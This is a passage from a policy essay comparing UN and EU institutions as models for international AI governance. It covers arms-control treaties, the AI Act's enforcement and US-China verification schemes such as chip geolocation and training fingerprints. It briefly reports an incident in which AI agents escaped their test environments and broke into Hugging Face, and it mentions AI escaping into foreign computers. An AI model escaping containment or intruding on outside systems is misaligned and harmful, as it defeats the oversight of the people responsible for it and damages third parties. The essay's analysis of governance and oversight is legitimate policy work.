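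John F. Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. South Africa dismantled six bombs and let inspectors check its records. The treaty is only one reason more countries do not have nuclear weapons. American pressure and security guarantees also kept allies such as South Korea and Taiwan from building them.

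The NPT has had one departure in more than fifty years, which is a good record for nuclear weapons but would not be good enough for pathogens that could kill billions. If each of 185 states had a 0.01% chance per year of leaving a treaty and building the weapon it forbids, which is slightly better than the NPT's record, the chance of at least one doing so within a century would be about 84%.

Enforcement depends on the UN Security Council. When the IAEA's board finds that a state has broken its safeguards agreement, it can report the state to the Council, where any permanent member can veto action. The Council has imposed sanctions on North Korea since 2006, but in March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored them.

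The diplomats who negotiated the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran found a way round the Security Council veto. Resolution 2231 lifted UN sanctions, but any party to the deal that complained of a serious breach could force a vote on keeping them lifted. Vetoing that vote would bring the sanctions back, so Iran's supporters on the Council could not use a veto to protect it. In June 2025 the IAEA's board found that Iran had broken its safeguards obligations. Israel and then the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites, Iran suspended cooperation with the agency, and inspectors lost track of about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, close to weapons grade. France, Germany and the United Kingdom then used the mechanism, and the sanctions returned in September 2025. The mechanism had prevented a veto from blocking the sanctions, but it could not make Russia and China, which refused to recognise them,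 carry them out.

The NPT also treats its members unequally. It lets the five states that hold the veto keep nuclear weapons because they tested one before 1967. In return, they promised to negotiate disarmament. New START, the last treaty limiting the American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026.

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, applies the same rules to all its members but has no way to check that they comply. The Soviet Union helped to write it, then expanded its biological weapons programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. When anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people, Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia did not admit the leak until thirteen years later.

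Biological material is harder to inspect than plutonium because a few bacteria can grow into tonnes, which makes counting it nearly useless, and because the same equipment makes vaccines and weapons. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention spent six years drafting a protocol with inspections, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. American officials said it would fail to catch cheats and would expose commercial and military secrets. In 2022 members set up a working group to agree on verification and other measures, preferably by the end of 2025, but the group missed that date. Donald Trump told the General Assembly in September 2025 that his government would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system.

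A member that suspects another of a violation can complain to the Security Council. Russia did this in 2022, when it made accusations about American-backed laboratories in Ukraine. Only China voted with Russia. The United States, the United Kingdom and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained. Russia's accusations were poorly supported, but a sound complaint against a permanent member would also fail.

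In September 2026 Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). The Biological Weapons Convention already bans states from developing these weapons by any method, and Resolution 1540 requires states to prevent anyone else from developing them. A further ban would therefore add little without checks on the AI systems themselves. Amodei also proposed a way for states to evaluate the most advanced systems.

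### A panel, a dialogue and a session on AI

The UN's institutions for AI so far resemble the biological case more than the nuclear one. In 2023 Secretary-General António Guterres backed calls for a new AI body. The Express Tribune's *UN Security Council meets for first time on AI risks* lists the IAEA, the International Civil Aviation Organization and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change as models for it. Members chose a body similar to the climate panel, which assesses research but does not carry out inspections.

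General Assembly Resolution 79/325 created two bodies in 2025. According to the United Nations, one of them, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, has 40 members from every region who serve in a personal capacity, independent of governments and companies. The panel assesses existing research on the non-military uses of AI but has no power to enter laboratories or demand data from companies.

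The Panel published a 59-page preliminary report on 1 July 2026, according to Media Rights Agenda's *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Benefits Will Depend on Governance* (2026). It covers seven subjects, including the science of AI, security and human rights. IISD (2026), a research institute that follows UN negotiations, reports that the Panel warned that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. At the launch, Guterres told governments not to wait (United Nations, 2026).

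The other body, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, is a forum for all 193 member states, with companies, academics and civil society groups also taking part. It cannot make rules, and its mandate is "to discuss international cooperation, share best practices and lessons learned" (quoted in Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting*). The Panel presented its report at the Dialogue's first meeting, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The next session is scheduled for May 2027 in New York (United Nations, 2026).

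A critic named Wilkinson predicted in 2025 that both bodies would be "mostly powerless", according to Newswav's *UN leaders are concerned about AI's potential harms*. This accurately describes their legal powers, but scientific assessments can still matter. The climate panel's first report in 1990 helped bring about a treaty two years later, though global emissions kept rising for decades afterward. The AI Panel's evidence could likewise persuade governments that AI is dangerous without making any of them stop.

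Events moved faster than the Dialogue's schedule. In the same month as the Geneva meeting, OpenAI agents escaped from their test environments and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* that the agents took about 17,600 actions over five days. The Panel did respond quickly by UN standards, with a brief on the risks of AI agents in September. It concluded that the incident gave no assurance that people could reliably control such systems, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي يحذّرون من «أخطار وجودية»*.

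On 23 September 2026 the Security Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), France called the meeting on the grounds that AI makes it easier to get knowledge useful for cyber, biological and chemical attacks. If that is right, the Council could treat AI as a threat to the peace. It could then legally impose binding rules on all states, as it did in Resolution 1540 to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists.

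The permanent members' speeches to the Security Council made an international agreement on AI look remote. France wanted states to write common rules within the UN. Michael Kratsios, speaking for the United States, said that dialogue on AI could not be allowed to "drift toward global governance". Russia wanted each state to decide its own controls and international talks to proceed by consensus, according to the Chinese news agency report *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026). The Chinese ambassador called for better regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation. The session ended without an agreement, as RMF24's *Bez porozumienia ws. AI na szczycie ONZ* reports, and the United States and China kept their own talks separate. The Council returned to AI on 24 November in a debate about drones and warfare, where Guterres said that "killer robots must have no place in our future",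 according to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026).

The American and Russian governments both wanted control of AI to stay national, though they agreed on little else that autumn. Either could veto a binding order. The United States is also home to OpenAI and Anthropic, so an order its government opposed would have little effect even if it passed.

At the September session, Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, said that his company had used a Chinese AI model to defend itself because the model had fewer restrictions than comparable American ones, according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. This supports the case for diversity, because the company would have lost that tool if one authority had imposed the American restrictions everywhere. But attackers can use a less restricted model too, so the example doesn't show that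 the benefit of differing rules outweighs the risk.

### Does the UN protect diversity only by being weak?

A sceptic can argue that the UN has tolerated political differences among its members because it lacks the power to remove them. It could not make Belgium change its tax code, let alone make China hold elections. On this view, the UN's record does not show what a stronger authority would do, and any authority strong enough to prevent catastrophe would be strong enough to end diversity.

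The Security Council's weakness explains much of why the United Nations has preserved political diversity. A Council without vetoes, controlled by one bloc, might well have called the other bloc's form of government a threat to peace. In 2011 the Council authorised force to protect civilians in Libya, and NATO's campaign ended with the overthrow of the government. Russia and China, which had abstained, complained that NATO had stretched the mandate, and they vetoed a series of resolutions on Syria in the following years. Those vetoes protected Syria's government from outside intervention and left Syrians exposed to its violence.

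But societies also need protection from conquest, and a strong UN has served diversity better than a weak one. If the UN could never act, small states would have only as much independence as their neighbours allowed. When Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the Security Council ordered sanctions within four days and later authorised force, and a coalition restored the country's independence in 1991. The Council gave Ukraine no such help in 2022 because Russia, the invader, had a veto.

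The best reply to the sceptic comes from the agencies with a single task. The smallpox campaign reached villages in dozens of countries under every kind of government and left the governments in place. The IAEA has inspected plants in Japan, apartheid South Africa and the Islamic Republic of Iran without asking any of them to copy another's constitution. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, an independent body that works with the UN, had verified the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons by 2023, everything that its members had declared. (Syria had declared only part of its stock, and went on using the rest.)

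These agencies could establish facts and sometimes certify that a danger had gone, but none could overpower a state that resisted. Their success shows that a detailed right of inspection is compatible with very different political systems, but leaves open whether a power to compel would be, because none of them had one.

The history of UN inspections in Iraq gives other rulers a reason to refuse inspectors, even if they have nothing to hide. In the 1990s American intelligence used the UN commission that was disarming Iraq as cover for spying on Saddam Hussein's government. In 2003 the United States invaded before UN inspectors had finished their work, although they had found no banned weapons programme. An agency that wants access to laboratories or data centres in rival states would need rules on who sees its findings, and staff whom no government could recruit as spies.

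### Human rights and permanent privileges

Bayer's proposal for an AI organisation leaves human rights out of the founding agreement so that rival states can join. By contrast, Article 1(3) of the UN's founding Charter makes respect for human rights one of the UN's purposes, and under Articles 55 and 56 members pledge to act together to promote it. In 1948 the General Assembly adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 48 votes in favour, none against and eight abstentions, among them the Soviet Union, Saudi Arabia and South Africa.

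The UN officially prefers societies with free speech and equal rights, and it has opposed colonial rule and apartheid. Dictatorships joined anyway, partly because they could decline most of the obligations. Two treaties of 1966 turned the Universal Declaration of Human Rights into law, but only for the states that ratify them. The United States has ratified only the treaty on civil and political rights, and China only the one on economic and social rights. An AI agreement might therefore be able to mention rights without driving autocracies away, but only if the mention had as little force as the Charter's.

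The UN Charter protects the power of the Security Council's five permanent members more firmly than it protects rights. An amendment requires ratification by two thirds of UN members, including all five permanent ones, so each of the five can block any attempt to remove its veto. The United Kingdom has a permanent seat with less than 1% of the world's population, while India has about 17% and no permanent seat. The Stimson Center, an American research institute, notes that the permanent membership still reflects the world of 1945.

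Article 23 of the UN Charter still names the Republic of China and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics as permanent members of the Security Council. The Chinese seat passed to the communist government in Beijing in 1971, and Russia took over the Soviet seat in 1991, after the Soviet state and its ruling ideology had collapsed. The Charter has thus preserved the privileges of five countries through several changes in their governing ideologies. It has locked in this distribution of power for eighty years, without AI or a world state, by giving each of the five a veto over amendments.

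## What the European Union shows

The European Union (EU) began as a narrow authority over coal and steel. In 1951 France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg agreed to put both industries under a common body so that France and Germany could not easily arm against each other again. The treaty was due to expire after fifty years. When it did, in 2002, the members transferred the body's powers to the EU instead of taking them back. By then the EU had its own currency, and it now makes law for 27 states and about 450 million people.

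### How the treaties divide power

Article 5 of the Treaty on European Union (European Union, 2020) sets three limits on EU action. Under conferral, the EU may act only where its members have given it power in the treaties. Under subsidiarity, it may use a power it shares with its members only if they cannot achieve the goal well enough themselves and the EU can achieve it better. Under proportionality, it may do no more than the goal requires.

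Article 4(2) adds that the EU must respect its members' national identities, including their political and constitutional structures. The EU's Court of Justice drew on this in 2010 when it let Austria refuse to register a woman's princely surname, because abolishing the nobility was part of Austria's identity as a republic. Under the same article, national security remains "the sole responsibility of each Member State".

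Where the EU has power, its law overrides national law. This rule, called primacy, has never been in the main text of the treaties. The Court of Justice established it in 1964, and the governments acknowledged it in a declaration when they signed the Lisbon Treaty in 2007. Some national courts accept it only within limits. Germany's constitutional court ruled in 2020 that the Court of Justice had exceeded its powers by approving a bond-buying programme, and Poland's constitutional court ruled in 2021 that parts of the Treaty on European Union conflicted with the Polish constitution.

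Most laws need a qualified majority in the Council, where ministers from the national governments vote. At least 55% of the states (15 of the 27) have to agree, so large states cannot ignore small ones. The states in favor must also contain at least 65% of the EU's population. Blocking a law takes at least four states with more than 35% of the population, so no state can stop a law alone.

EU decisions on tax, foreign policy and treaty changes still require unanimity. In early 2026 Hungary, with about 2% of the EU's population, held up a €90 billion loan to Ukraine for two months (Liboreiro, 2026, *EU approves €90 billion loan for Ukraine after Hungary lifts controversial veto*).

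### The AI Act from proposal to enforcement

No treaty gives the EU power over AI as such. The European Commission, which proposes EU laws and enforces many of them, based the AI Act mainly on a power to harmonise national rules so that goods and services can cross borders. American judges interpreted a similar power over commerce broadly enough to cover wheat that a farmer grew for his own use. The EU's Court of Justice has sometimes been stricter. In 2000 it annulled a ban on tobacco advertising because much of the ban had little to do with trade between member states, and the EU had to pass a narrower one.

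| Stage | The AI Act | What a national parliament can do |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Commission, April 2021 | Object within eight weeks |
| Negotiation | Council and European Parliament reach a deal in December 2023 | Press its own minister, or bind the minister's vote where national law allows |
| Adoption | European Parliament in March 2024, Council in May 2024 | Have its government challenge the law in court |
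| National measures | From August 2024 | Pass laws on national authorities and penalties |
| Enforcement of the rules for general-purpose models | Commission, from August 2026 | Nothing formal |

Under the European Union's *Protocol (No 2) on the Application of the Principles of Subsidiarity* (2016), each national parliament has two votes, 54 in total. If parliaments with a third of the votes argue that a proposal breaches subsidiarity, the Commission must review the proposal but may keep it by giving reasons. If the objecting parliaments hold a majority of the votes and the Commission still keeps the proposal, 55% of the Council's members or a majority of votes in the European Parliament can reject it.

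National parliaments have reached the lower threshold three times, in 2012, 2013 and 2016, but never the higher one. The Commission withdrew only the 2012 proposal. The Court of Justice has never annulled a law for breaching subsidiarity. This may be because EU lawmakers respect the principle, but it is also hard for a court to rule that 27 governments were wrong to think they needed a common rule.

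Another gap is that national parliaments have no formal chance to object to rules added after the eight weeks have passed. This happened with the AI Act. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no chapter on general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots and AI agents. Negotiators added those rules later, and they are the most centralised part of the law, with the Commission supervising companies directly.

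National governments did have a say. France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules for these models in late 2023. Together they had about 47% of the EU's population, but they needed a fourth state to block the law. They settled for changes to the text, and all 27 governments endorsed the final version.

### What is uniform and what is not

Some of the AI Act's rules are the same in every member state. For example, the Act bans social scoring and requires chatbots to identify themselves as AI.

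Members choose the authorities that enforce the rules for most other AI systems, and they set many of the penalties up to a common ceiling. They also decide whether their police may use live facial recognition in public places, which the Act allows only for a few purposes, such as preventing a terrorist attack.

The Act excludes military, defence and national security uses. If France trained a military model larger than any commercial one, the Act would not let the Commission inspect it. The Act also excludes research and testing before a model reaches the market, which may make it harder to apply to incidents like the break-in at Hugging Face, where the agents had escaped from a test.

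These exclusions make sense for a law that regulates a market. A world authority meant to prevent catastrophe would need access to the most dangerous military and experimental projects, but it would have little reason to regulate how shops label their chatbots.

### Powers over general-purpose models

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents from the companies that make general-purpose models, evaluate the models, order changes and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). It can also restrict access to a model. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

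The makers of the most advanced models have extra duties to reduce the risk of large-scale harm, including biological incidents and loss of control. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if training it took more than 10^25 computing operations, a hundredth of the threshold in Forethought's draft treaty. Companies have to notify the Commission when a model passes the Act's threshold, but they do not need the Commission's approval to train it.

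The Commission can change this threshold, a power similar to the one that looked open to abuse in the draft treaty. But the European Parliament or the Council can block a change within three months, and either can revoke the Commission's power to make changes. This is safer than letting one body set the limits of its own power, and a world authority could adopt the same checks.

The European Commission sent its first formal requests for information under the AI Act in August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as 29 August. One set of requests covered safety, security and outside evaluation, and the other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Uuk (2026) reported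 in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had, where these had affected the EU, and what they had changed in response.

By late November the Commission was still asking questions. In an open letter that Uuk describes, the signatories urged EU leaders to move on to evaluations, fines and, if necessary, removal from the market. They also wanted the EU to build the capacity to check companies' claims, since the strictest duties depend largely on what companies declare about themselves. Building that capacity will take staff. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the new powers began. A panel of 60 independent experts supports the work, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls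 on tech giants*.

In July 2026 the EU also amended the law through a package called the AI Omnibus. It postponed the rules for high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applicants, from August 2026 to December 2027, and the rules for systems built into regulated products to August 2028. It also banned, from 2 December 2026, AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. So the EU can change its laws, though a single member that regrets a law cannot repeal it.

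The EU also faces pressure from outside powers. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under another law, Donald Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price", according to Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. That threat may weaken enforcement against dangerous models. But a global regulator would face no such outside restraint, whether or not that restraint is welcome.

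### When members stop sharing the values

The UN Charter sets very few requirements for how members govern themselves, whereas the EU's founding treaty requires new members to meet standards of government. Article 2 lists the values on which the EU rests, including democracy, the rule of law and the rights of minorities. Article 49 opens membership only to European states that respect them.

A member can abandon those values after joining. Article 7 provides for this in three steps:

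1. Four fifths of the Council, with the European Parliament's consent, can find a clear risk of a serious breach.
2. The heads of all the other governments, voting unanimously and again with the Parliament's consent, can find that the breach is serious and persistent.
3. The Council can then suspend some of the state's rights, including its vote, by a qualified majority. Its obligations continue.

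The EU has opened only two such cases and has never reached the second step, because one ally is enough to protect the accused. Viktor Orbán, then Hungary's prime minister, promised to protect Poland this way. Even without such promises, requiring unanimity makes enforcement unreliable. If each of the other 26 governments had an independent 5% chance of siding with the accused, they would all vote against the accused only about 26% of the time. In a body of 193 states, the same assumption would give about 0.005%.

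Withholding money worked better. EU institutions did this through several procedures, including a 2020 regulation that allows cuts when breaches of the rule of law put the EU's budget at risk.

| | Poland | Hungary |
|---|---|---|
| Article 7 case | Opened by the Commission in December 2017 | Opened by the European Parliament in September 2018 |
| Main complaint | Political control of judges | Corruption, courts, media freedom and minority rights |
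| Funds at stake | Up to €137 billion | Nearly €22 billion in regional development ("cohesion") funds, and about €10 billion in pandemic recovery money |
| Change of government | After the election of October 2023 | After the election of April 2026 |
| Position in late November 2026 | Funds opened in February 2024 and case closed that May | Most funds open or close to payment, case still open |

Poland also incurred more than €500 million in daily fines for refusing to suspend a disciplinary chamber for judges. The Commission reopened access to the funds soon after Donald Tusk's government presented a plan to restore independent courts. Presidents allied with the defeated party have since blocked much of the promised legislation, so the EU released the funds as much for planned reforms as for completed ones.

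Hungary's case shows that a government under financial pressure from the EU can apply pressure in return if it has a veto. In December 2022 the Council suspended €6.3 billion for Hungary under the 2020 regulation, while other rules blocked the rest of its cohesion money. A year later the Commission released €10.2 billion after Hungary made some court reforms, as Portfolio's *European Commission unblocks €10.2 billion of cohesion funds for Hungary* (2023) reported. The release came the day before a summit at which Orbán had threatened to veto membership talks with Ukraine, and the European Parliament sued the Commission over it.

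Péter Magyar's Tisza party ended Orbán's sixteen years in power on 12 April 2026. By 29 May the new government had agreed terms with the Commission (Pala, *EU unlocks billions in funds for Hungary after reform progress*, 2026). On 13 October the Council lifted its 2022 suspension of €6.3 billion, but only €4.2 billion was still recoverable (Portfolio, *Megszületett a várva várt döntés*, 2026). Another €2.2 billion stayed blocked over academic freedom. On 20 November the Commission found that Hungary had met all but one of the conditions for the €10 billion in recovery money (Euronews, *Commission partially clears Hungary’s €10bn cash on rule of law*, 2026).

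The Article 7 case was still open when the European Parliament debated it on 24 November. According to tportal's *Mađarska mijenja zakone i vraća europski novac*, members expected to vote in December, and nobody had yet secured the two-thirds majority needed to close the case.

Withholding funds won partial reforms from the old governments in both countries, but the EU released most of the money only after elections had replaced them. It is less clear how much the lost money contributed to Orbán's defeat. Klára Dobrev, a Hungarian socialist, told the Parliament that he had built his system with European funds and that it collapsed soon after they stopped. But his defeat came more than three years later, and voters had other grievances. Financial pressure of this kind relies on voters who can still remove a government that loses the money.

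Withholding EU funds also relies on the target being a net recipient. France and Germany broke the EU's limits on budget deficits in the early 2000s, and in 2003 their fellow finance ministers put the procedure against them on hold. The tool may not last even against poorer members. Italy's government wants to drop rule-of-law conditions from the 2028–34 budget, a position that Il Foglio's *Funds released to Hungary* (2026) deplores.

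Orbán's allies call the whole procedure blackmail. Kinga Gál, a member of the European Parliament from his party, complains that the EU now applauds a government that is driving out its opponents, according to Origo's *Brüsszel megdicsérte a Tisza-kormányt az LMBTQ-jogok kiterjesztése miatt* (2026). Origo loyally supported Orbán's government, but Gál has an understandable example in the constitutional amendment that ended the terms of four constitutional judges, including the court's president, on 1 September. Magyar's supporters reply that Orbán had packed the court with allies. Perhaps the court could not have become independent unless they were removed, but the Commission would surely have objected if Orbán had dismissed judges the same way.

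The dispute also covers moral questions on which societies differ. Tineke Strik, who leads the Parliament's work on the case, wants Hungary to repeal a law restricting children's access to books and films about homosexuality, according to Euronews' *MEPs on track to end article 7 against Hungary* (2026). That condition can be defended on the grounds of equal rights for gay people, but it goes well beyond preventing catastrophe, and a world authority that imposed it would lose dozens of members at once.

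### The price of leaving

Article 50 of the Treaty on European Union allows any member to leave, and no other member can veto its departure. After the state gives notice, its membership ends when a withdrawal agreement takes effect. If there is no agreement, membership ends two years after the notice, unless all members agree to extend that period.

The United Kingdom voted to leave the EU in June 2016, gave notice in March 2017 and left on 31 January 2020, after three extensions. It followed EU rules for another eleven months. No one tried to keep it in by force, as the American government did with the eleven states that seceded in 1860 and 1861.

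Leaving the EU was expensive for Britain. The Office for Budget Responsibility, Britain's official forecaster, assumes that post-Brexit trading arrangements will make the economy about 4% less productive in the long run than if the country had stayed. This is an estimate, since the alternative cannot be observed. The exit was also incomplete. Northern Ireland still applies many EU rules on goods to keep its border with Ireland open, and British AI companies that sell to Europeans must follow the AI Act, though their government no longer has a vote on it.

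Even so, people elsewhere could watch the experiment and draw conclusions from it. Leading parties in France and Italy that had talked of leaving the EU or the euro stopped doing so. If Britain had prospered, they might have decided otherwise. Political diversity is supposed to make such comparisons possible, and this one required a country that could stand outside the common rules.

### Varied members or like-minded ones

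The philosopher Attila Tanyi, introducing a collection of papers on world government, called the EU arguably the crowning achievement of states' institution-building since 1945. He saw Brexit and "illiberal democracy" in Hungary and Poland as signs that this trend had halted. Hungary and Poland have both changed governments since he wrote, which weakens part of his evidence.

The EU has a good deal to like for someone who wants both safety and diversity. After seventy years of pooling power, it has 24 official languages, six monarchies and 21 republics. France spends around 30% of its national output on public social programmes, and Ireland less than half that share (though the profits of multinational companies inflate Ireland's output). Malta bans almost all abortions, while Ireland legalised them in 2018 after a national referendum.

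Patel's worry that federated bodies gather power at the centre is partly right about the EU. The EU has gained power in every decade, through new treaties, court rulings and crises, and in 2020 its members agreed to borrow up to €750 billion together. But its ordinary budget is only about 1% of its members' income, while American federal spending is more than 20% of national income. It has no army, and national officials carry out most of its laws. The members' refusal to hand over taxes and soldiers slowed the growth of its mandate more than the written limits did.

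On a less encouraging view, the EU could leave its members so much freedom because it had already excluded the states that would have been hardest to accommodate. Spain, under Franco, asked for talks in 1962 without success. The European Community froze much of its agreement with Greece after the colonels' coup of 1967. Both countries joined only after they had become democracies. Every member also has a market economy and has abolished the death penalty. The fact that these selected states get along is therefore weak evidence of how an unselected group would do.

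The European Parliament declared in 2022 that Hungary was no longer a full democracy. Yet for years Hungary kept applying most single-market rules, and its ministers kept voting for ordinary laws, which suggests that technical cooperation can survive some disagreement about democracy. But Hungary was a small country that wanted the EU's money, and the 26 other members could usually outvote it. A majority of such members would be a much bigger problem.

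### Without shared values or an outside

Several of the EU's rules could work in a world authority with autocratic members, because they don't require every member to hold free elections. Governments could list the authority's powers and leave all others to states, let national parliaments or governments object to a proposal, and let them stop the authority from redefining the limits of its own powers.

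The voting rule would work less well globally. In a body of 193 states, India and China would together have about 35% of the population, so with any two allies they could probably block any decision. The United States, with about 4%, would need a lot of help to block anything. V-Dem, a Swedish research institute that classifies political systems, counted 91 autocracies with 72% of the world's people in 2024. These states would meet the population requirement by themselves and would need only about 16 more states to meet the requirement for the number of states. The United States and most other democracies would not accept binding rules on those terms.

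A deeper difficulty is that a world authority could not rely on national courts as the EU does. The EU has no police force that can make a government obey, so it depends on national judges to rule against their own governments and on those governments to accept the rulings. That is why the Commission fought so hard over the independence of Polish judges. In China or Russia, no judge could order the leadership to shut down a forbidden AI project. A world authority would have to use inspections and other evidence that outsiders could check for themselves.

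EU members have refused to pool the powers that such an authority would need most. Since the late 1950s, European inspectors have checked civil nuclear material, including in France, under a separate treaty that exempts material meant for defence. If France will not let its closest partners inspect its weapons, an American or Chinese government is unlikely to give more access to a body that includes both allies and rivals.

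The EU has also always had the benefit of a world outside it. American protection through NATO meant its founders did not have to agree on defence. Britain could leave and still trade with the rest of the world, and people who disliked the EU's rules could move to a country without them.

The EU can also refuse a state that wants to join, but only because states can exist outside it. Morocco applied in 1987 and was told it was not a European state. The same rule is now an obstacle for Canada, where nearly 60% of people in one poll were open to joining. An essay from Elysian Press raises the possibility of such countries joining only the parts of the EU that suit them. Norway already does something similar by belonging to the single market but not the EU. A world authority could offer partial membership in trade or research, but a ban on making pandemic pathogens would have to cover everyone.

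When Poland and Hungary weakened their courts, they belonged to a larger union of democracies that could withhold money from them, and opposition parties in each country could promise to restore its full standing in that union. If a world authority weakened its own courts, no larger union could put pressure on it.

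## An AI agreement between rival political systems

The United States and China lead the world in AI, and no higher authority could punish either for breaking an agreement. Each would therefore want to check for itself that the other was complying. Its inspectors might need to examine chips, training runs, models and accidents, any of which could reveal government or company secrets.

### Counting and locating chips

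Anyone can copy software, but only a few factories can make the specialised chips that developers use to train the most capable models. Inspectors could register each chip at the factory, follow it to a data centre, and use sales records and surprise visits to check that it was still there.

The chips could also help prove their location. A trusted server would send a chip a coded question that only that chip could answer, and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 5 milliseconds is at most 750 km away. If someone secretly moved a chip from Singapore to Shanghai, about 3,800 km away, its reply to a server in Singapore would take at least 25 milliseconds.

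This check does not reveal what the chip is computing. A complete register would still be sensitive, because it would show a rival how much computing power a country's army had and which buildings to bomb. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the leading AI chips, over suspicions that outsiders could track or disable its H20 chips. Nvidia denied that they could. The company has since developed location software that customers can choose to install, which is useful for finding stolen chips but does far less than an international register would require.

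So far governments have controlled chips in order to compete. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in other countries' data centres, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. American officials were also investigating possible chip smuggling, as Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports. China is building its own chip industry, so a register would have to cover Chinese factories too.

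### Limits on training runs

Inspectors who know where the chips are can estimate how large a model someone could train on them. The table assumes that a chip like Nvidia's H100 performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and draws 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling.

| Size of training run | Where the threshold comes from | Chips needed to finish in 100 days | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 operations | Ban in the proposed halt | About 290 | 0.4 megawatts |
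| 10^25 operations | Extra duties under the EU's AI Act | About 2,900 | 4 megawatts |
| 10^27 operations | Approval under Forethought's draft treaty | About 290,000 | 400 megawatts |

A site that draws 400 megawatts uses as much electricity as a city, and satellites can find it. A site that draws 0.4 megawatts uses about as much as a large supermarket. A low limit therefore requires much more intrusive inspection than a high one.

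Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose the lowest limit in the table, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that considers advanced AI likely to cause human extinction. Their agreement would also require monitoring of every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips. Sixteen H100s would need about five years to reach 10^24 operations, so anything smaller is fairly safe to ignore. But 16 H100s cost only about half a million dollars, and many universities and medium-sized companies own more than 16.

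A registered data centre could also hide a forbidden training run among its permitted work. In 2023, the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to detect this. Each chip would occasionally save a short digital fingerprint of the model it was training. The developer would keep a full training record, and inspectors would rerun small parts of the training to check that the fingerprints matched. If a forbidden run used 1% of the chips, inspectors who checked 300 chips at random would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one used in that run.

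The fingerprints reveal almost nothing, but repeating part of the training requires the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and some of its training data, which are trade secrets and sometimes military ones. Chatham House, a British foreign policy institute, says that China cannot accept outside access to confidential weights and training processes. A sealed computer inside the host country could repeat that part of the training and report only whether the fingerprints matched. But both sides would have to trust that computer, and each already suspects the other's hardware. By late November 2026, neither government had announced that it would accept such checks from the other.

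### Testing models and reporting accidents

A limit on computing power is a crude way to prevent danger, because a small model may be good at designing pathogens while a large one may be harmless. Inspectors could instead test what a model can do. They would need to test it without its public safeguards and confirm that the developer had not substituted a less capable version.

Tests can prove that a model is dangerous but not that it is safe. If a model does something disastrous once in every 10,000 attempts, 1,000 tests will miss it about 90% of the time. The results are also sensitive, because a rival who sees that a model can break into power stations learns what weapon its owner has. Most regulators still depend on what developers report or voluntarily let them see, according to Chatham House. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*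 (2026) reports that Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said in November that he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The two countries could exchange methods without giving each other access to any model.

Reporting accidents is the least intrusive of these controls because it doesn't require letting inspectors in. But an honest report can reveal that a secret model exists and how it got past its developer's security, so governments will be tempted to keep quiet. The Soviet Union did not publicly acknowledge the 1986 Chernobyl disaster until a Swedish power plant had detected the radiation. An AI that escapes into foreign computers may leave no such trace, and Australia learned of the breach it suffered from the company responsible.

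The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents. Public statements did not say who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Even an agreed definition of a serious incident would help, because each government could then tell whether the other had broken its promise to report one.

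### Enforcement between nuclear powers

Each country could enforce the rules on its own companies with licences, fines and prison sentences. It is harder to deal with a government that breaks the rules. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) considers responses ranging from sanctions to destroying infrastructure. A coalition might bomb a small country's data centre, but neither the United States nor China could safely bomb the other's.

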